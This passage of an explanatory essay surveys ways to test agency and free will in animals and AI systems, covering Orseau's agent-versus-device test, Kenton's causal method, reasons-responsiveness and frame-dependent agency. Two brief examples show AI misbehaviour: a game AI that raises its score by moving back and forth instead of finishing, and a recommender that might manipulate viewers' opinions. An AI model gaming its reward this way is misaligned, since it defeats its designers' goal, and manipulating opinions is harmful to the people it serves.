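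This makes a part of free will measurable, but variability alone is a poor sign of it. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, also moves in ways nobody can predict for long, but it isn't an agent. The fly differs because it can use its variability to find food or escape, so the test also needs some evidence of a goal.

The fly recordings also don't show whether agency requires indeterminism, because a deterministic process could produce the same clusters and gaps. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) explains that the philosopher Helen Steward believes agency does require indeterminism, even in very simple animals.

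### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks we should decide whether a system is an agent by asking how best to predict it. In what he calls the physical stance, we predict its behavior from the laws of physics and what we know about its parts. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess computer can predict its moves much better by assuming that it wants to win than by calculating what its circuits will do.

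Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a statistical test. They compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour: that it is pursuing some goal (an "agent") or that it is following a fixed rule for responding to its inputs (a "device"). If both are equally likely beforehand,

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, and D its probability if the system is a device.

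Suppose a beetle comes to five forks in a maze, and the food is to the left at three of them and to the right at two. The beetle takes the path towards the food every time. If it is looking for food and chooses correctly 90% of the time, the probability of this behaviour is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If it follows the rule "turn left" 90% of the time, the probability is 0.9³ × 0.1², or about 0.0073. The probability that the beetle is an agent is then

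0.59 / (0.59 + 0.0073) ≈ 0.99

If the food had been to the left at every fork, the observed turns would have had a probability of 0.59 under both explanations, and the answer would have been 50%. An observer can distinguish the goal from the rule only at forks where they predict different turns.

A critic can object that "turn left" was too weak a rule to compare with, since the rule "left, left, right, left, right" might fit the beetle's path perfectly. But there are 32 such rules for five forks, and nobody had reason to pick that one in advance. If all 32 are equally likely, D is the average over them, which is 1/32, or about 0.031. The same averaging applies to the agent hypothesis. If the beetle was equally likely to have any of four goals, and only food explains its path, A falls to about 0.15 and the probability of an agent to about 83%.

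Orseau and colleagues applied the method to a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanations were rules for choosing a direction from the triangle's last move and whatever was in front of it. The agent explanations were attempts to reach one of the balloons. Their results imply these odds:

| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
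| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 100 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 were enough | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon gave stronger evidence of a goal than the perfect route to the magenta one, because the clumsy route was longer and the blue balloon was hard to reach by accident. The random walk shows a weakness of the method. Neither explanation fitted the walk well, and it was classed as a "device" only because that explanation fitted slightly better.

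The result also depends on which goals the observer allows. In another trial, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then change goals. If agents had to keep the same goal throughout, the odds were about a trillion to one that the triangle was a device, but if they could switch goals, the odds favoured an agent even more heavily.

A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it is colder than the setting" and the goal "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of it. A falling stone is easier to describe by Newton's laws, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo only reacted to the position on the board, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of the network's numerical weights.

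### Changing what an action does

Orseau's method uses only what a system actually does, and Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, think this can mislead. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe works as well as any plug an engineer might choose, but it isn't trying to stop the water. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become less willing to pay.

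Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with a probability of 90% and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and slips to the opposite side otherwise. If it sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is

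(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70

and if it sets off to the left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse, and the mouse slips to the wrong side 75% of the time. The two chances swap, and a mouse that knows this should set off to the left in order to end up on the right. Moving the cheese to the other side would also make it change direction.

A system can respond to a change without being an agent. A metal bar gets longer when the room gets warmer, but it would do so even if its length affected nothing else. To exclude such cases, an experimenter cuts the link between the behaviour and its effects. If the mouse's choice no longer affected where it went, it would have no reason to adjust to the ice or the cheese, and its adjustments should stop. A similar test shows which outcomes the mouse wants for their own sake. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese,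 the mouse should stop adjusting to the ice, which would show that it wanted to be in the right-hand square only because of the cheese.

A thermostat fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, and the room gets colder. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone isn't an agent, while the thermostat together with the process that created it is.

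They say the same about most AI systems that learn by trial and error and then stop learning. The training process is an agent, because it would have produced different behaviour if actions had led to different results, but the finished system generally isn't. Recent language models seem to be an exception. Their developers usually fix their internal numbers after training, but if a user tells a model that a button now does the opposite, it can press a different one. Models that finish the games in ARC-AGI-3 can work out what a button does without being told.

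The mice with long practice are harder to classify. When pressing the lever began to delay the drink, they kept pressing more than the others did. By Kenton's standard, a mouse can be an agent in most of its life but much less of one when pressing a particular lever. That seems a reasonable way to describe habits, in people as well as mice.

The same test can reveal what an AI system is trying to influence. Suppose developers want to know whether their video recommendation program is manipulating viewers' opinions. They can ask whether it would recommend different videos if the videos affected viewers' opinions differently. If it would, its influence on opinions is more than a side effect.

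In practice, the experimenter has to make the system aware of each change, and some changes are hard to carry out. The method also assumes that separate agents have different goals. When Kenton and colleagues applied it to a person and a robot with the same goal, it counted them as a single agent.

### Responding to reasons

Most compatibilists think free will requires more than pursuing a goal. A woman deciding whether to take a job has several goals, and she can ask which of them matters most. On one common view, her choice is free to the extent that it responds to her reasons, meaning that she would have chosen differently given good enough reasons. The devaluation test changes a single reason, the value of a food. An experimenter testing the woman's choice could change several, such as the salary, the city or what the company makes.

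The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza made a form of responsiveness to reasons a condition of moral responsibility. How responsive a person must be is difficult to decide. If a responsible person must act differently whenever she has sufficient reason to, then nobody is responsible for eating a third slice of cake against their better judgement. If she only has to act differently for one possible reason, then a man with a severe compulsion is responsible as long as he would stop for a fire. Fischer and Ravizza chose a standard between these two.

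Ville Kokko's *Free Will, Reasons-Responsiveness and Artificial Intelligence*, in the proceedings of the British AI society AISB (2025), treats responsiveness to reasons as a matter of degree instead, which makes it easier to measure. A researcher could give smokers reasons to put out a cigarette, such as ten pounds, a hundred pounds, a doctor's warning or a child coming into the room, and record which ones lead them to do it.

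Counting successes may not be enough to tell a conviction from a compulsion, however. Martin Luther is supposed to have said that he could do no other when he refused to take back his writings. Threats didn't move him, so on a simple count he might look as compulsive as the heaviest smoker. Kokko argues that an addiction overrides a person's interests taken as a whole, whereas a conviction like Luther's expresses a judgement about what is best, all things considered. An experimenter could look for this difference by varying the kind of reason offered. Luther said he would change his mind if scripture or plain reason proved him wrong, but a smoker may be entirely convinced by the case against smoking and still smoke.

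Kokko also explains how a choice can be both open and reliable. He starts from the philosopher Christian List's argument that people's choices can be undetermined at the level of psychology even if physics is deterministic. The same state of mind can correspond to many arrangements of molecules, so a complete description of someone's thoughts may leave several futures possible. But if every free choice must be undetermined in this sense, the woman who knows that the berry is deadly might still eat it for no reason. Kokko proposes that her options stay open while her reasons determine which one she takes. She could eat the berry, in the sense that nothing would stop her if she had a reason to, but she reliably chooses not to because she knows it is deadly.

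### Free will in AI agents

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies his approach to machines. He thinks we should ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to regard a system as an agent that can choose between alternatives and control what it does. He would not use Aaronson's test or Lloyd's, because he thinks we shouldn't look for a mysterious property, an indeterministic algorithm or unpredictability.

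Martela (2025) concludes in *Artificial intelligence and free will* that some AI agents already meet these conditions. He considers agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and the means to act, and that set their own goals, plan how to reach them and adjust the plans as they go. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes the two cases he examined: Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a set of fictional killer drones. He told ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* that if something meets all three conditions, "we can't but conclude that it has free will".

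The drones are a weak part of the case because they are imaginary. They can illustrate the definition, but they can't provide evidence that any machine meets it. Voyager is real, and Martela's argument about it is partly empirical. According to The Debrief, he says we need to assume that the latest AI agents have free will if we want to understand and predict them. Researchers could check that claim as Orseau and colleagues checked the triangle, by comparing how well rival descriptions predict what Voyager does next. If describing Voyager as pursuing a goal gives the best predictions, that only supports the first condition. A further test would have to show that describing it as choosing freely predicts something that describing it as pursuing goals and planning does not.

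*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects to List's willingness to ascribe free will to a system without conscious experience. It cites research in which people called robots free only if they presumed that the robots were conscious. This is evidence about the ordinary concept of free will, but List can answer that he offers a useful replacement for that concept. The paper's other concern is that companies could evade responsibility by blaming the algorithm, which is a good reason to be careful about what we say in court but isn't evidence about what the machine can do.

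Kokko is more cautious than Martela. He describes an AI system that maximises its score in a computer game by moving back and forth on the spot instead of trying to reach the end. It pursues its one goal efficiently, but it has nothing to weigh that goal against, so he calls it only a partial agent. He thinks a competent agent has to balance several goals. For example, someone running to a flag in the middle of a field should stop if a badly injured person is lying in the way. He admits that his ideas are very abstract and need connecting with real AI systems. He also asks only whether it would make practical sense to hold such systems responsible, not whether they really would be responsible.

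Researchers could test whether an AI agent responds to reasons by having it choose a supplier and then changing one fact at a time. Some changes would be good reasons to choose differently, such as news that the supplier had sold unsafe parts. Others would be irrelevant, such as a change in the order of the list. If the agent switched in 18 of 20 cases with a good reason and 1 of 20 irrelevant cases, it would be responding to reasons. If it instead switched in 15 of the 20 irrelevant cases, it would mostly be responding to how the researchers presented the choice. People would make some mistakes of both kinds, so a human comparison group would be useful.

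Even a perfect score wouldn't convince everyone that a system has free will. In the same AISB volume, Samuel Michaelides sets out the philosopher Galen Strawson's argument that no one can be ultimately responsible for what they do. A person acts as she does because of the way she is. To be ultimately responsible for her act, she would have to be responsible for the way she is, which would require earlier acts for which she was responsible, and so on back to before she could make decisions. Since people don't choose their genes or parents any more than an AI agent chooses its training, anyone who uses this argument to deny free will to machines has to deny it to people too.

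### The feeling of agency

Psychologists also measure the "sense of agency", the feeling of having caused a result, and researchers could easily mistake this measure for a test of control. In *Voluntary Action and Conscious Awareness* (2002), Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras had people press a key that produced a tone 250 ms later, and judge the time of each event on a clock like Libet's. People placed the press 15 ms later and the tone 46 ms earlier than when each happened alone, so the interval seemed to last about 189 ms. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch instead, the twitch and the tone seemed further apart than they were. Psychologists call the shortening "intentional binding" and use it as a sign of the sense of agency.

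People can feel in control of events they didn't cause. A pedestrian who presses the button at a crossing where the lights run on a timer may feel that she made them change. People can also feel less control over actions they chose to perform. In a 2016 experiment by Emilie Caspar and colleagues, people showed less binding when someone ordered them to harm another participant than when they chose to do so themselves. They were still agents, because they pressed the key deliberately and could have refused. A court that treated weak binding as proof of lost control would therefore excuse people who harm others under orders.

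Binding may not be specific to the feeling of agency. In 2019 Suzuki and colleagues found a similar effect when people merely watched a virtual hand press a button, which suggests that binding partly reflects any belief that one event caused another. Measuring it also depends on people's reports of when things happened, so it can't be used to test a fly or a thermostat.

### Whether agency depends on a frame of reference

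The thermostat is on the boundary for Orseau and colleagues, and for Kenton and colleagues it is an agent only together with its designers. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that such differences are unavoidable. They start from a definition in which an agent has four properties, and claim that nobody can check any of them without first making a choice that the system itself doesn't settle:

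- **A boundary.** The observer has to decide what belongs to the system. If a man feels his way with a stick, the stick can count as part of him or as part of his surroundings.
- **Being the source of its actions.** A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it isn't the source of the movement, and a bird flapping its wings is. But the causal test for this depends on which variables the observer includes.
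- **A goal.** Every system behaves as if it had some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees might "want" 20 degrees, and a rock might want to convince everyone that it is a rock. The observer needs a rule for excluding such goals.
- **Adaptation.** A program that responds differently to different inputs seems to adapt. But it may always give the same response to the same input, and then an observer can also describe it as following one rule that never changes.

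Kenton and colleagues had already accepted that the result depends on which variables the model includes. A researcher who left the cheese out of the model of the mouse would conclude from the method that the mouse's goal was to be in the right-hand square.

Agency can still be tested even though the result depends on a frame of reference, as velocity does. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h is moving at 5 km/h relative to the carriage and 105 km/h relative to the track. Both figures are correct, and anyone can check them. Two researchers who agree to test the thermostat without its designers, and to count only adaptation to a rewired heater, will get the same answer. A third who includes the designers may get a different answer without contradicting theirs.

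The comparison with velocity is incomplete, though. Physicists have a rule for converting one observer's figure into another's (here, adding 100 km/h), but nobody has one for agency. Abel and colleagues say that they have not yet defined reference frames mathematically or proved their claim. Until someone does, a researcher who knows that a system is an agent in one frame may have to run a new test to find out whether it is one in another.

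The second difference makes agency less relative than velocity. The carriage and the track are equally good frames for describing motion, but some frames for agency are much better than others. If we say that a mouse wants cheese, we can predict what it will do when the cheese moves. Saying that a rock wants to be a rock doesn't help us predict anything new. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but also suggest that researchers might choose frames by how well they predict and explain. If that works, most reasonable observers will agree that mice are agents and rocks aren't, and will disagree mainly about borderline cases such as thermostats.

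People who care about blame may find it hard to accept that agency depends even this much on where the boundary is drawn. If a company's safety rules lead an employee to cause an accident, the agent is the employee under one boundary and the company under a wider one. A judge who has to decide whom to punish can't just report both results, as a scientist can.
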